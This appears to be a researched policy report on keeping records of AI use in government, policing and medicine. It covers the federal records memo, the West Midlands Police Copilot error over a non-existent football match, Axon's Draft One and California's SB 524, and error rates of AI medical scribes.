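| Outputs | Staff save them in an agency system and use them in official business | Nobody acts on them |
| Meeting notes | Staff circulate them, or they are the official account of the meeting | The user wants them only as a reminder |
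| Logs of AI use | The agency captures and uses them, for instance in an investigation | They serve only to refresh the user's memory |
| Software | The agency writes it, commissions it or significantly modifies it | It is a commercial product such as ChatGPT or Gemini |

An agency can set stricter rules for particular work. For example, the guidance suggests that staff who answer freedom of information requests might have to keep the prompts they use to search for documents, in case the agency must later prove that it searched properly.

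The memo's "audit trail" is really a log of a user's queries and the answers. Some products let employees turn on logging themselves. In one of the memo's two scenarios, an employee does this while exploring topics for a white paper, then changes the paper's subject and never uses or shares what she found. Her log is probably not a record. In the other, an agency logs everything its staff do on its AI platform, and its security department suspects one employee of misusing resources. That employee's log becomes a record when the department captures it and investigates.

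Until that happens, even a complete log of the agency's AI use need not be a record, and retaining it "does not establish" that it is one. An agency needs approval from the National Archives to destroy records but may delete non-records at any time, so it could delete the log before anyone has a reason to open it.

Each type of record has a schedule, an approved rule that sets its retention period, or how long the agency must or may keep it. The memo points agencies to two existing categories that allow early destruction. A transitory record is one the agency needs for less than 180 days and does not need for any legal or financial obligation. Staff can destroy it once they no longer need it. An intermediary record is used to create a later record, and staff can destroy it once the later one exists.

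Most drafts from a language model seem to fit the intermediary category, since people usually ask for a draft in order to turn it into something else. The finished document follows the retention schedule for its type. An email that a model wrote is kept as long as any other email, and "the fact that AI was used is secondary". This is a sensible way to decide how long to keep an email, but it doesn't help a reviewer who wants to know which parts the model wrote.

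### Three Kingsland exchanges under the federal tests

The memo binds only federal agencies, so it has no force in Kingsland. But a federal official could have the same conversations in a personal ChatGPT account and copy only the useful text into the agency's files.

The prompt that produced the data centre rules is a borderline case. The official typed it as part of the job and relied on the answer, and both facts favour treating the exchange as a record. But the chat is on OpenAI's servers, no colleague has seen it, and the memo's example of a prompt that counts as a record is one that staff have saved in an agency system. If the official emailed ChatGPT's draft to colleagues, that copy would be a record, but probably an intermediary one, which the agency could destroy once the final rules existed. A reviewer might then find the reference to a heavy industrial zone with nothing to explain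 it.

The agency would have to keep the fee resolution from the backflow package because it is an official document. The three replies of "yes" are the evidence that the model proposed the resolution and the official merely agreed. But nobody circulated those replies, and they had no further use once the text was finished, so an agency could easily class them as non-records, or as intermediary records if someone had saved them.

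The email to Floore would also be a record, under the schedule for emails. The instruction to reword it would probably not be a record while it stayed in the official's account. If an inspector looking into the missing hearing put the chat in the case file, it would become a record, as the suspected employee's log does in the memo's scenario. The rule would therefore protect the most revealing of the three exchanges only after an investigator had found it.

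The memo does not cover evidence for litigation, so an agency that expects a lawsuit may still have to keep chats that the memo would let it delete. Some AI output easily meets the tests for a record. The ChatGPT answers in the NEH case, for example, would probably be records, because Fox pasted them into spreadsheets that went to the acting chairman.

### The dispute over a narrow rule

A month after the memo came out, Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argued in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions effectively shield their decisions from oversight. The Kingsland exchanges support this argument, because in each the final document would survive but the evidence of how the official and the model produced it could lawfully disappear. In a social media post, Marcum (2026) read the memo as treating prompts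 as records only if an agency maintains them on its own systems, and objected that there seemed to have been no chance to comment.

Marcum's reading fits the memo's examples better than its general tests. The list of circumstances includes reliance on the text in a decision and doesn't mention where the text is stored, but the examples of prompts and outputs that count as records all involve saving them in an agency system. The memo also restates agencies' duty to document how they form and carry out their basic policies. An agency could cite that duty to justify keeping the prompt behind a new policy, or cite the examples to justify not keeping it. The choice will often fall to the employee, who can avoid making a record by not saving the chat in an agency system.

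There is a reasonable case for the narrow rule. The statute does not define everything officials write at work as a record, and agencies have long treated rough notes and uncirculated drafts as non-records. An official who writes three openings for a letter may throw two of them away, and it would be odd if typing them into a chatbot changed that. Under a broader rule, a department with thousands of staff would also have to store, search and eventually review an enormous number of trivial exchanges. Spell alone averaged nearly two sessions a day.

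The other main argument is that officials think less freely when they expect others to read their first thoughts. Kentucky has applied this reasoning to chatbots. In September 2025, Josh Wood asked Louisville's government for the ChatGPT histories of staff in the mayor's office. The city refused, calling them "notes and preliminary drafts", which state law exempts from disclosure, and added that AI outputs need human review and are not a finished product. Wood appealed to the state's attorney general, who found in *25 ORD 365* (2025) that Louisville had not broken the law. *"Preliminary" by Policy?*, an article on the *Kentucky Law Journal*'s website, explains that the attorney general saw employees who type into an AI tool as brainstorming and processing ideas.

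"Brainstorming" describes many prompts fairly, but it describes outputs less well. When ChatGPT proposes a schedule of fees, the proposal is more like a memo from an outside adviser than the official's private thought. Kentucky's courts have also held that preliminary investigative material can lose its exemption once an agency adopts it. By analogy, a draft would be hard to call preliminary after a council had passed it almost word for word.

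The Kentucky decision also concerns whether records can be withheld, while the federal memo concerns whether they must be kept. Louisville could withhold the chats from Wood without destroying them, so a court or an auditor with stronger powers might still obtain them later. If the National Archives' main worry were candour, it could have told agencies to keep the exchanges that led to decisions and restrict who could read them. The volume of material is a stronger objection to keeping everything, but it doesn't justify discarding the few exchanges behind an adopted policy.

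The memo also doesn't cover the president, whose records come under separate rules. In autumn 2026, two senior House Democrats pressed for records of President Trump's chatbot use, according to *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* (Dille, 2026).

### State and local rules

Some states presume the opposite. North Carolina's public records law, like the federal statute, defines a record partly by whether an official "made" or "received" it in connection with public business. UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* concludes that an official who uses a chatbot for work makes a record by typing the prompt and receives another when the answer arrives, even if nobody saves the answer in a government system. Under that reading, all three Kingsland exchanges would be public records as soon as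 they took place, and the state's retention rules would apply to them.

In California, it is less certain whether prompts and outputs are open to disclosure. Choi (2026), in *Public Records Act Meets AI*, wrote in April that requests already reaching cities might soon test the question. One requester had asked a city for its "generative AI records" and information about how employees used the tools.

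Broad rules are hard to follow if an agency can't retrieve the chats. JD Supra's *Navigating the Digital Tide*, which advises public ports in Washington state, warns that staff who use AI tools without saving the history risk unlawfully destroying public records. It recommends designated accounts and suggests that ports consider requiring employees to log in. It adds that a records officer may be unable to search conversations scattered across individual accounts on other companies' platforms. Kingsland had this arrangement. Hsieh got the transcripts because Spell chose to export them, and a less willing official could have sent only a few screenshots.

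The Florida League of Cities' *Records Retention and Logging Guidelines for AI Use* (2026) suggests a short log entry for each use, giving the tool, the date and department, the general purpose, any official document or decision that used the output, the person who reviewed and approved it, and whether sensitive data was involved. For higher-stakes uses, such as permits, enforcement and eligibility for services, the league wants more detail and longer retention. If Spell had kept such a log, it would name whoever approved the backflow fees, which his ChatGPT history cannot show. But the basic entry does not include the wording of the exchange, so it would not show that ChatGPT had suggested the fee resolution.

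## Police documents: an invented football match and the rules on AI drafts

A British chief constable twice gave Members of Parliament the wrong answer when they asked whether his force had used AI to prepare a report on football supporters. The report mentioned a match that never took place. A short log entry like the Florida league's, which lists the tool, the date and the resulting document, would have answered their question.

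Aston Villa, a Birmingham club, were to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. West Midlands Police, the local force, expected protests over the war in Gaza. On 16 October the city council's safety advisory group, in which the police and other bodies advise on safety at large events, decided that Maccabi's fans should not attend. The group relied mainly on the force's advice. The prime minister called the decision wrong, and the home secretary asked Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, to examine the police evidence.

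### How the match got into the police file

Guildford (2026), a letter to MPs from Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, traces how the false item reached the advisory group. On 5 September the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The silver commander, who planned the operation, received the result by email that day and noted it in his plan. On 17 September the intelligence manager repeated it at the first meeting under the gold commander, who had overall charge. It then went into a written report dated 23 October, which stated that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. The advisory group considered the report the next day.

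Mark Roberts, who leads football policing nationally, told MPs that Maccabi had played in Britain before, but that the national football system held nothing on those visits because police had recorded no incidents. One MP asked whether that was itself the answer. An empty search result is easy to leave out of a report, but this one was available to the police and was more informative than the invented match they included instead.

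### Two denials and a correction

The Home Affairs Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the Home Office, questioned Guildford on 1 December. He said the match came from "social media scraping", not an AI search. He also told Cooke's inspectors that the force had not used AI for the report. On 6 January 2026, he told the MPs "We do not use AI" and said an officer had googled the fixture, according to the transcript in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Mike O'Hara, an assistant chief constable, also said that nobody had used AI.

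By his own account, Guildford learned about Copilot three days later. He wrote to the committee on 12 January to correct his evidence and apologise. On 14 January, the home secretary published the inspectorate's preliminary findings. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, reports that one interviewee called the match "an AI hallucination", meaning a falsehood that a model presents as fact.

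The Google story had some basis, as Guildford wrote in his letter of 15 January that a football officer did search Google, in addition to the intelligence manager's Copilot search. The force seems to have looked for the source of the error, found a real search and stopped looking. O'Hara knew on 6 January that the item had come up at the first gold meeting. He and Guildford could therefore trace it to 17 September, but they were wrong about its source twelve days before that.

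The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), published on 22 February, accepted that Guildford had not intentionally misled MPs. It found that others in the force knew about the AI search by 6 January, and criticised Guildford's "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not finding out. The committee also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had initially told Guildford or O'Hara about it.

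Guildford had retired by then. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026) opened an investigation on 19 January that covers the force's use of AI and its officers' record-keeping. By the IOPC's update on 26 August, investigators had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence. They had notified Guildford, another senior officer and a member of staff that they were under investigation for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. The member of staff allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The notices do not necessarily mean that any of the five will face disciplinary proceedings.

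### How much the false match mattered

The invented match probably had little to do with the ban. Commanders heard about it in mid-September but kept planning to host the visiting fans. They changed their minds after a video call on 1 October with Dutch police, who had dealt with serious disorder when Maccabi played Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Roberts called the Dutch information the "tipping point", and Guildford agreed. The written report that mentioned West Ham came a week after the advisory group's decision.

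The report still had some influence, because the group's chair intended to use it for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue" on 24 October. The IOPC says the report underpinned the ban. That description fits the 24 October reconsideration better than the original decision.

Other AI output may have mattered more. The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query. It also says the gold commander's letter of 10 October, six days before the decision, contained some information from an AI search. The doubtful claims in that letter include a figure of 2,000 Dutch officers and a statement that people had been thrown into the river. The committee does not identify which of them came from Copilot.

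Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the October report. Apart from the West Ham match, they all made the trouble in Amsterdam look worse or Maccabi's fans look more dangerous. The report said the fans had thrown members of the public into the river, whereas Dutch police told inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently put there by a pro-Palestinian group. It also said several Dutch officers had been injured, but the Dutch knew of only one, who had lost some hearing.

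Cooke concluded from this pattern that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already expects, had affected the force's recommendation and how strongly the force argued for it. He found no evidence of antisemitism or malign intent. Seven errors in the same direction are good evidence of bias, but they don't show which errors began with Copilot, a misheard remark or an officer's exaggeration.

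### What the force failed to keep

The notes of the call with the Dutch police would have been the best evidence for separating those causes. Nobody recorded the call. Chief Inspector Mick Wilkinson, who took part, made handwritten notes, turned them into an email on 9 October and disposed of the originals. Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said or how Wilkinson had understood it.

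The email is a record of the call, but Wilkinson sent it eight days later. By then the force had briefed the advisory group once, and on the same day the group's chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale" for excluding the fans. Neither Cooke nor the committee suggests that this request affected the email, but a reviewer with the handwritten notes could have checked whether it did.

The missing notes make it hard to establish where the October report got its figure of 5,000 officers deployed in Amsterdam. Guildford told MPs that the figure was a professional assumption about the total over several days. The Dutch police told inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 as the figure for an Israeli national team match in Paris. Either someone at West Midlands Police presented an estimate as fact, or someone misunderstood a remark about another city.

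Cooke also found that, for a number of key documents, the force gave his inspectors no evidence that officers had made notes at the time. Officers had instead written records long after the events. *Internal Audit Annual Report 2025/26* (Joyce, 2026) names poor record-keeping as a common root cause of the weaknesses that the force's internal auditors found elsewhere. The auditors did not audit the football operation, and they judged the force's controls adequate overall.

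The council's recordings of the advisory group's meetings were much more useful. Cooke could use them to establish that the police briefing on 16 October, when the group made its decision, did not repeat the false statements in the gold commander's letter. The written minutes had caused confusion, because MPs took the phrase "in absence of intelligence" in the minutes of 7 October to mean that the police had no intelligence to support a ban. Guildford replied that the silver commander had been talking about Aston Villa's own fans, which anyone with the recording can check.

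### The record that would have exposed the error

The most useful record would have been a source note beside the match in the silver commander's plan. The note needed only to identify the source as Copilot, and give the date, 5 September, the intelligence manager's question, and whether anyone had confirmed the answer. Whoever drafted the October report could then have seen that the match came from an unchecked chatbot answer and compared it with a list of Maccabi's past fixtures. Even if the drafter had missed the note, Guildford would have had the correct explanation before his first appearance in Parliament.

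The email of 5 September may already have contained this information, but Guildford did not say in the letter whether the email named Copilot. If it did, the force had the record it needed and either did not consult it or did not pass on what it found. A copy of Copilot's full answer, with any links, would also have shown whether the model had invented the match outright or misread a web page.

People who use a tool without permission have a reason to leave it out of a source note. An automatic log of Copilot use on the force's computers would not depend on their honesty, but somebody would have to look through it, and it would miss a search on a personal phone. A check on the finished report looks more reliable. The force had a structure for validating intelligence, but some of the material in the October report never went through it, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match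 had no part in preparing the report. If that officer had been able to reject any statement without a source, the intelligence manager's silence would not have been enough to get the invented match into the report.

### How Draft One writes a police report

In the West Midlands, AI supplied a few claims in a report that people wrote. Some American police officers use AI to draft entire incident narratives, which prosecutors may rely on when deciding whether to bring charges. In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, examined Draft One, a product that writes these drafts. Its manufacturer, Axon, also sells body-worn cameras.

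Draft One uses only the audio from an officer's camera. A variant of ChatGPT turns the recorded conversation into a narrative, much as AI scribes do for doctors, and inserts placeholders in square brackets where the officer might add something. The officer fills in or deletes the placeholders, corrects mistakes, and signs a statement that he has reviewed the text and made it consistent with his own recollection. He then copies the text into the police report. In the version EFF examined, the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window.

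Only the final report and a sparse log remained. The log recorded that an officer had requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings, but not what the AI had written or what the officer had altered. If an officer had generated several drafts from the same recording, nobody could compare them. Axon also told one police department that a bug had, on at least three occasions, let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

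Even finding the reports written with Draft One was difficult. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months by searching for the product's name in the disclosure line it required at the end of each report. Axon had better information than its customers. When the police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to answer a journalist's request, a company representative exported the data from Axon's internal records.

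Axon had chosen not to keep the drafts. One of its product managers said it did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors, who in the United States may have to hand evidence over to the defence. In a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon argued that Draft One followed normal police practice, in which only the final, approved report is saved. Another Axon employee compared the drafts to the versions an officer goes through in a word processor.

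That comparison would be fair if the officer had written the first version. EFF replies that a Draft One report has two authors, and that the text Axon's software produces and the text the officer approves should count as separate records. EFF's argument is stronger, because a defence lawyer can question the officer but not the software. The point about disclosure is also a weak defence of deletion, since the other side often has good reason to see a draft that would be awkward to disclose.

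Some prosecutors considered AI-assisted police reports too risky to use. The prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refused to accept any police narrative written with AI assistance, though it hoped such reports would become reliable.

### California's SB 524

California addressed the missing drafts with a law, SB 524, which the governor signed on 10 October 2025, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The California Public Defenders Association, whose members represent people who cannot afford a lawyer, sponsored the bill. Its director, Kate Chatfield, argued in a California Senate press release that police narratives too often become "the default truth", even when they contain errors.

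The law requires every police agency to have a policy on AI-written reports. Each such report must name the AI program and state that AI wrote it fully or in part. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the officer who prepared the report must sign to confirm that he has reviewed it and that the facts are true. The disclosure makes AI-assisted reports searchable, as the disclosure line did in Palm Beach County, but a label on the whole report doesn't show which sentences the AI wrote.

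A reviewer needs the first draft for that, and the agency must keep the draft as long as it keeps the official report. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill defines a first draft as "the initial document or narrative produced solely by AI". The draft does not count as the officer's statement, so a defence lawyer could not treat a mistake in it as something the officer asserted.

The agency must also keep an audit trail. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI legislation, describes this as a record of who used the AI and of any footage involved. A lawyer can use the record to identify which footage to compare with the draft.

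An earlier version of the bill, which LegiPlex reproduces, would have required agencies to keep every draft. According to the California Legislature (2025), late amendments confined some duties to "first drafts" and "official" reports and narrowed the audit trail. Agencies had until 1 January 2026 to adopt their policies, and some published guidance does not reflect these changes. The law firm note LCW's *SB 524 creates recordkeeping requirements for AI assisted police reports* states that agencies must keep all drafts and record who made edits, which would produce better records than the law requires.

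If an officer generates three drafts from one recording, rejects the first two and edits the third, the narrower rule's definition, read literally, requires the agency to keep only the first. A lawyer who compared that draft with the official report would attribute to the officer every change the model made between the first draft and the third. Keeping every draft would prevent this, and the extra text would take up almost no space compared with the video.

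The final bill made the agency responsible for the audit trail, according to the official digest on CalMatters, whereas an earlier version placed that duty on the AI program. A police department therefore can't excuse a missing trail by saying that its supplier's software doesn't make one. EFF concluded that Draft One, as it worked in July 2025, could not comply with the bill because it did not retain first drafts. To comply, a California department using that version would have had to save each draft itself before the officer closed the window.

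### Comparing a draft with the final report

Imagine that an officer stops a man called Reyes outside a hardware store. The AI produces this first draft from the sound recording:

> I asked Reyes whether he had taken the drill and he said yes. He said his brother had paid for it that morning. [Describe Reyes's appearance and behavior.] He agreed to let me look in his bag.

The officer signs this version:

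> I asked Reyes whether he had taken the drill and he said yes. Reyes was sweating and avoided eye contact. He agreed to let me look in his bag, where I found the drill.

Reyes's lawyer would learn nothing about his brother from the official report alone. The first draft shows that the AI attributed an innocent explanation to Reyes and that the officer removed it. It also shows that the AI wrote the apparent confession, and that the officer added the sweating and lack of eye contact to fill a placeholder for that kind of detail.

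Comparing the draft with the official report does not show why the officer made the deletion. He may have wanted to hide a possible defence, or he may have remembered that a bystander mentioned the brother and corrected the software's mistake. The recording might show who spoke. It is also the only good way to check the confession. EFF points out that people say "yeah" to show that they are listening, and asks whether the AI might treat this as an admission. If Reyes said it while the officer was still talking, the draft and the official report are both wrong, and comparing them would not reveal the error because they agree.

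To check the detail about sweating, the lawyer would need the video. Even clear footage could not show whether the officer noticed the sweating at the time or would have mentioned it without the placeholder.

As in Kingsland, an unchanged sentence does not show whether anyone checked it. It would help to record when the officer requested the draft and when he signed the statement, because the time between them is the most he can have spent on the text. If he signed a long report after forty seconds, he can't have read it properly. A supervisor could also compare many of his reports with their first drafts, since an officer who never changes a word in a hundred reports is probably not reading them closely.

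None of this shows what the officer remembered before he saw the AI's draft. The memory errors Zindulka and colleagues found appeared within a week, and an officer may testify months after an arrest. If he had dictated two or three sentences before opening the draft, a court could also compare those with the official report.

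## Clinical notes and AI scribes

Clinical notes have more readers than police reports, which are mainly for prosecutors and courts. A clinical note is the account a doctor, nurse or other clinician writes of each contact with a patient. It helps the writer remember the case and colleagues take over the patient's care. Insurers use it to decide what to pay, and lawyers on both sides study it if treatment goes wrong. The Washington Medical Commission's *Medical Records*, guidance from the state's medical regulator, adds quality assurance, research and teaching to these uses.

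These readers want different things. A nurse starting a night shift wants a short account of what is wrong and what to watch for. A lawyer defending the doctor wants every normal finding and every option the doctor ruled out. In the United States, insurers have had the most influence on what notes contain. As Kuhn, Basch and colleagues (2015) explain in *Clinical Documentation in the 21st Century*, a position paper for the American College of Physicians, billing guidelines issued in 1995 and 1997 tied the fee for a consultation largely to what the doctor had written down. Doctors could be fined or even prosecuted for breaking the rules, so they padded their notes with phrases such as "ten point review of systems was negative".

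The padding didn't make the bills reliable. Kuhn and colleagues cite a federal inspector's finding that doctors had coded 26% of such claims too high and 14.5% too low. In January 2021, the government reduced the need to count examination findings, according to *Problem-oriented documentation*, a paper on note-writing software. Three months later, a federal rule gave American patients easy access to their own notes. *For Whom the Note Scrolls* (Wise, 2024) cites a survey in which 22% of physicians felt that sharing notes with patients had made the notes less valuable to other clinicians.

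### Weed's problem-oriented record

In the 1950s Lawrence Weed, then a professor at Yale, thought his trainees' notes were chaotic and that this affected their reasoning. *Medical Records that Guide and Teach (Part I)* (Weed, 1968) called for a more organised record. Doctors at the time typically wrote about all of a patient's conditions together, which made each one hard to follow. In Weed's system, the doctor lists the patient's problems and writes about each one separately under four headings: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the doctor finds), assessment and plan.

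Suppose a woman has diabetes, a sore knee and new breathlessness. Under the heading "Breathlessness", her doctor writes that she wakes at night gasping, her ankles are swollen and she has gained three kilograms in a week. The doctor then writes that heart failure is more likely than a chest infection because she has no fever, and that she will have a heart scan and start a drug to remove fluid. A colleague can check each step. If the plan had been antibiotics, the colleague would notice, without asking the doctor, that it didn't match the assessment.

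This was an early attempt to make a professional's reasoning reviewable, and it spread quickly. By 1973, 73% of American medical schools taught some form of it. It can't guarantee that a note records the doctor's real reasoning, because a doctor who has already chosen a treatment can write an assessment to fit. But Weed also valued the writing itself. Wise quotes him as wanting the student to go "through the labor of organizing his thoughts", which a student who accepts a finished draft from an AI scribe doesn't do.

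### Corrections and audit logs

Clinicians have long had a way to correct a note without destroying evidence. On paper, the author draws a single line through the mistake so it stays legible, then writes the correction beside it with a signature and date. A late entry gives both the time of writing and the time of the event. A nurse who remembers at six o'clock that she gave a painkiller at two writes an entry timed at six that records the dose as given at two, rather than squeezing a line in above the three o'clock entry.

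The Washington Medical Commission says every entry in an electronic record needs a date and an identified author, and the original must remain retrievable through a "secure and permanent audit trail". Patients in Washington who think a note is wrong can add a short statement of their own.

Hospital software also keeps a log of who opened a patient's record, when and from where, and what they changed. Lawyers usually call it the audit trail. New York Appellate Digest's *Audit Trail, i.e., Metadata Showing Who Accessed Plaintiff's Medical Records* (2019) reports an appeal ruling that a patient who had lost a limb to infection after surgery could obtain this log from the hospital. A federal court in Illinois reached a similar result after a child died following brain surgery and the parent received two apparently different charts. The court held that the privilege protecting hospitals' internal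 reviews did not cover the log, according to Mid-Atlantic Health Law TOPICS's *Is Metadata Privileged?*

*What If It's the EP's Word Against an EMR Timestamp?* describes a malpractice case in which the timestamps conflicted with an emergency physician's note. The physician had written that an ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, was complete and showed a heart attack. According to the timestamps, the ECG was ordered at 23:57 and completed at 00:45, 15 minutes after the completion time in the note. The patient's lawyer could use the discrepancy to suggest a delay.

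The log doesn't settle who was right. Dean Sittig, a professor of biomedical informatics quoted in the same article, says doctors and nurses often document care afterwards, so a timestamp may show when someone typed the entry, not when the care took place. A time printed on the tracing would be better evidence. Logs have a similar weakness as evidence of what people knew. *Electronic fingerprints are making some malpractice claims indefensible* describes a claim that depended on when a physician learned of a patient's scan result. The hospital's data showed when a nurse had opened the radiology software, but the lawyers could only presume that she had read the report and passed it on.

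A log is also of little use to a patient who can't get all of it. *Audit Trail Use in Medical Negligence Cases*, by the law firm Abramson, Brown & Dugan, describes a dispute in which one patient's record existed in three versions. The log showed the practice's chief operating officer in the record while the physician was editing it. The practice withheld the full data, claiming its software could not display the edits, and the firm hired an expert in electronic records. The firm represented the patient's side, so its account is partisan.

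### The cost of a complete note

Detailed notes take up a lot of clinicians' time. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* cites a survey of nearly 1,400 emergency physicians in which 31% said they spent more than six hours a week on notes after their shifts. In another survey, surgical trainees reported spending at least 30% of an 80-hour week on the electronic record, according to *Ambient AI Scribe Technology and Perceived Documentation Efficiency Among Surgeons*. Both figures are self-reported. In the simulated consultations in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, writing notes by hand took 36.3% of the encounter.

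Clinicians save time by copying old text forward and using templates that fill in normal findings. Kuhn and colleagues defend both practices if the clinician checks the result, because much of a routine examination is the same each time. But they say that copying produces long, repetitive notes that hide the important findings, and that an error can pass from one note to the next. One doctor had recorded a patient's aortic valve replacement in the hospital's notes, but at the patient's office visit he left the template's "normal" entry in place. He later testified that he typically "just hit enter" to save time.

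A reviewer who finds the same sentence in ten notes cannot tell whether the doctor checked it ten times or once. Kuhn and colleagues propose that the software tag reused text with its original source. The Washington Medical Commission wants notes to distinguish a history the author took from one copied from a colleague's note. Text from an AI scribe needs the same kind of label, because the clinician who signs it did not write it.

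### What the trials of AI scribes found

An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft a note. The clinician is supposed to correct the draft and sign it. Hospitals have bought these tools mainly to save time and reduce exhaustion, and the randomised trials mostly measured those effects.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to use Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or their usual way of working. Compared with the control group, time spent on notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla and by 1.7% with DAX Copilot, though the 1.7% fall could easily be chance. Physicians in both scribe groups reported less exhaustion, and said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

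The saving is much smaller than the 69% reduction in the simulated consultations. One likely reason is that physicians in the trial used their scribe in only about a third of visits. The simulation also found no significant difference in total encounter length. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review that pooled results from several studies, rated the evidence for time savings as low-certainty.

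In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) randomly divided 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin into three waves. With extreme values removed, time spent on notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day. Exhaustion fell too, but professional fulfilment did not rise significantly, according to Consultant360.

The Wisconsin team also scored 6,110 notes on how well they supported the diagnosis codes used for billing. Notes written with the scribe averaged 6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94 for other notes. But a note can support those codes well and still leave out something the patient said.

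The supplier could change the scribe without notice during the trial, so the researchers monitored its performance and found no drift. A hospital that neither monitors its scribe nor logs the software version would struggle to show which version of it produced a disputed note.

### Omissions and inventions

AI scribes make two main kinds of error: they leave out things that matter, and they add things nobody said. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) counted both at the University of California, Davis. During two months in 2024, 31 physicians who had volunteered to try a scribe produced 7,545 notes with it, and they checked 356 of the drafts for anything missing that they would have included and anything the scribe had made up. In 33 drafts, the scribe misused something said in the visit, for example by recording a spouse's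 anxiety medication as the patient's.

Two other papers summarise earlier counts. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites Asgari and colleagues, who had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* covers studies by Song and colleagues and by Grolleau and colleagues.

| Study | Material | Omissions | Invented content |
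|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 drafts from real visits | 64 drafts (18%) | 41 drafts (11.5%) |
| Song and colleagues | 50 notes | 6 | 1 |
| Grolleau and colleagues | 100 summaries | 25 | 2 |
| Asgari and colleagues | 12,999 sentences | 3.45% | 1.47% |

The rates aren't comparable, because the researchers used different software and counted different things, but omissions outnumber inventions in every row. The true gap at Davis may be wider, because the physicians checked the notes from their own visits, typically about four hours afterwards, and wouldn't notice that a remark was missing if they had forgotten it themselves.

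Most of the errors at Davis were minor, and 68% of the drafts had no recorded problem. But 19 of the 356 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another left out a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue.

A later clinician might notice the aspirin because it looks odd beside the rest of the note, but nothing in the note would suggest that the weight loss is missing. Kuhn and colleagues observe that doctors often treat a blank as a negative, assuming for instance that a patient with no diabetes code doesn't have diabetes. As with police drafts, comparing the scribe's draft with the signed note won't expose an error that appears in both. A reviewer would need the recording, the transcript or somebody's memory of the visit to find it.

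Ontario's auditor general found similar faults when she examined how the province had chosen scribes for its doctors. Evaluators had played simulated consultations to 20 products. Nine invented content, 12 recorded the wrong drug, and 17 missed important mental-health details in at least one test (Canadian HR Reporter, *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*). Sources disagree about how current these results are. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) says evaluators ran the tests before the province recommended 20 scribes to doctors in 2024, whereas the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) links the findings to tools in use through summer 2025.

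The notes' ratings also depend on who judges them. In Wisconsin, a language model scored a sample of 7,966 notes, giving them an average of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US veterans, gave recordings of five standard visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human clinicians. Thirty human raters then scored the notes without knowing who had written them. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the human notes scored higher in every case. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports that the gap reached 23 points on a 50-point scale.

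The veterans' study is the better guide to accuracy because the humans and the AI all worked from the same recording. But the comparison may favor the humans, who wrote their notes without other patients waiting, while the AI notes were drafts that no clinician had corrected.

### Keeping or deleting the recording

Health organisations in England can delete the best evidence of these errors soon after the visit. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows an organisation to keep only the summary once a clinician has signed it as accurate and adequate, and to delete the recording and transcript, except for material needed to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. The suggested script for clinicians promises patients that "The recording will be deleted once I have checked that the notes are accurate."

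California's rule for police reports is stricter because it requires the first AI draft to be kept. NHS England recommends labelling a letter or summary as written with an AI scribe's help and reviewed by a clinician, but that label has the same limits as California's.

Privacy is a strong argument for deleting the recordings. A consultation can include a patient's account of an affair, a relative's illness or a crime. Clinicians have always left such things out of the notes when they were irrelevant to care, and NHS England tells them to consider doing the same with a scribe's summary. Keeping the recording would preserve everything they left out. Patients who know this might say less, and stolen recordings would do far more harm than stolen notes.

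The argument for keeping recordings is that errors are often discovered later. Patients have a right to copies of the recording and transcript while these exist, and NHS England tells organisations to pause deletion once a request arrives. But a doctor may sign the note the same afternoon, and the software may then delete the audio automatically. A patient who reads the note a week later and finds her allergy missing has nothing left to request. Her doctor may remember the visit no better than she does, and the note will probably carry more weight than either person's memory because it was written on the day of the visit.

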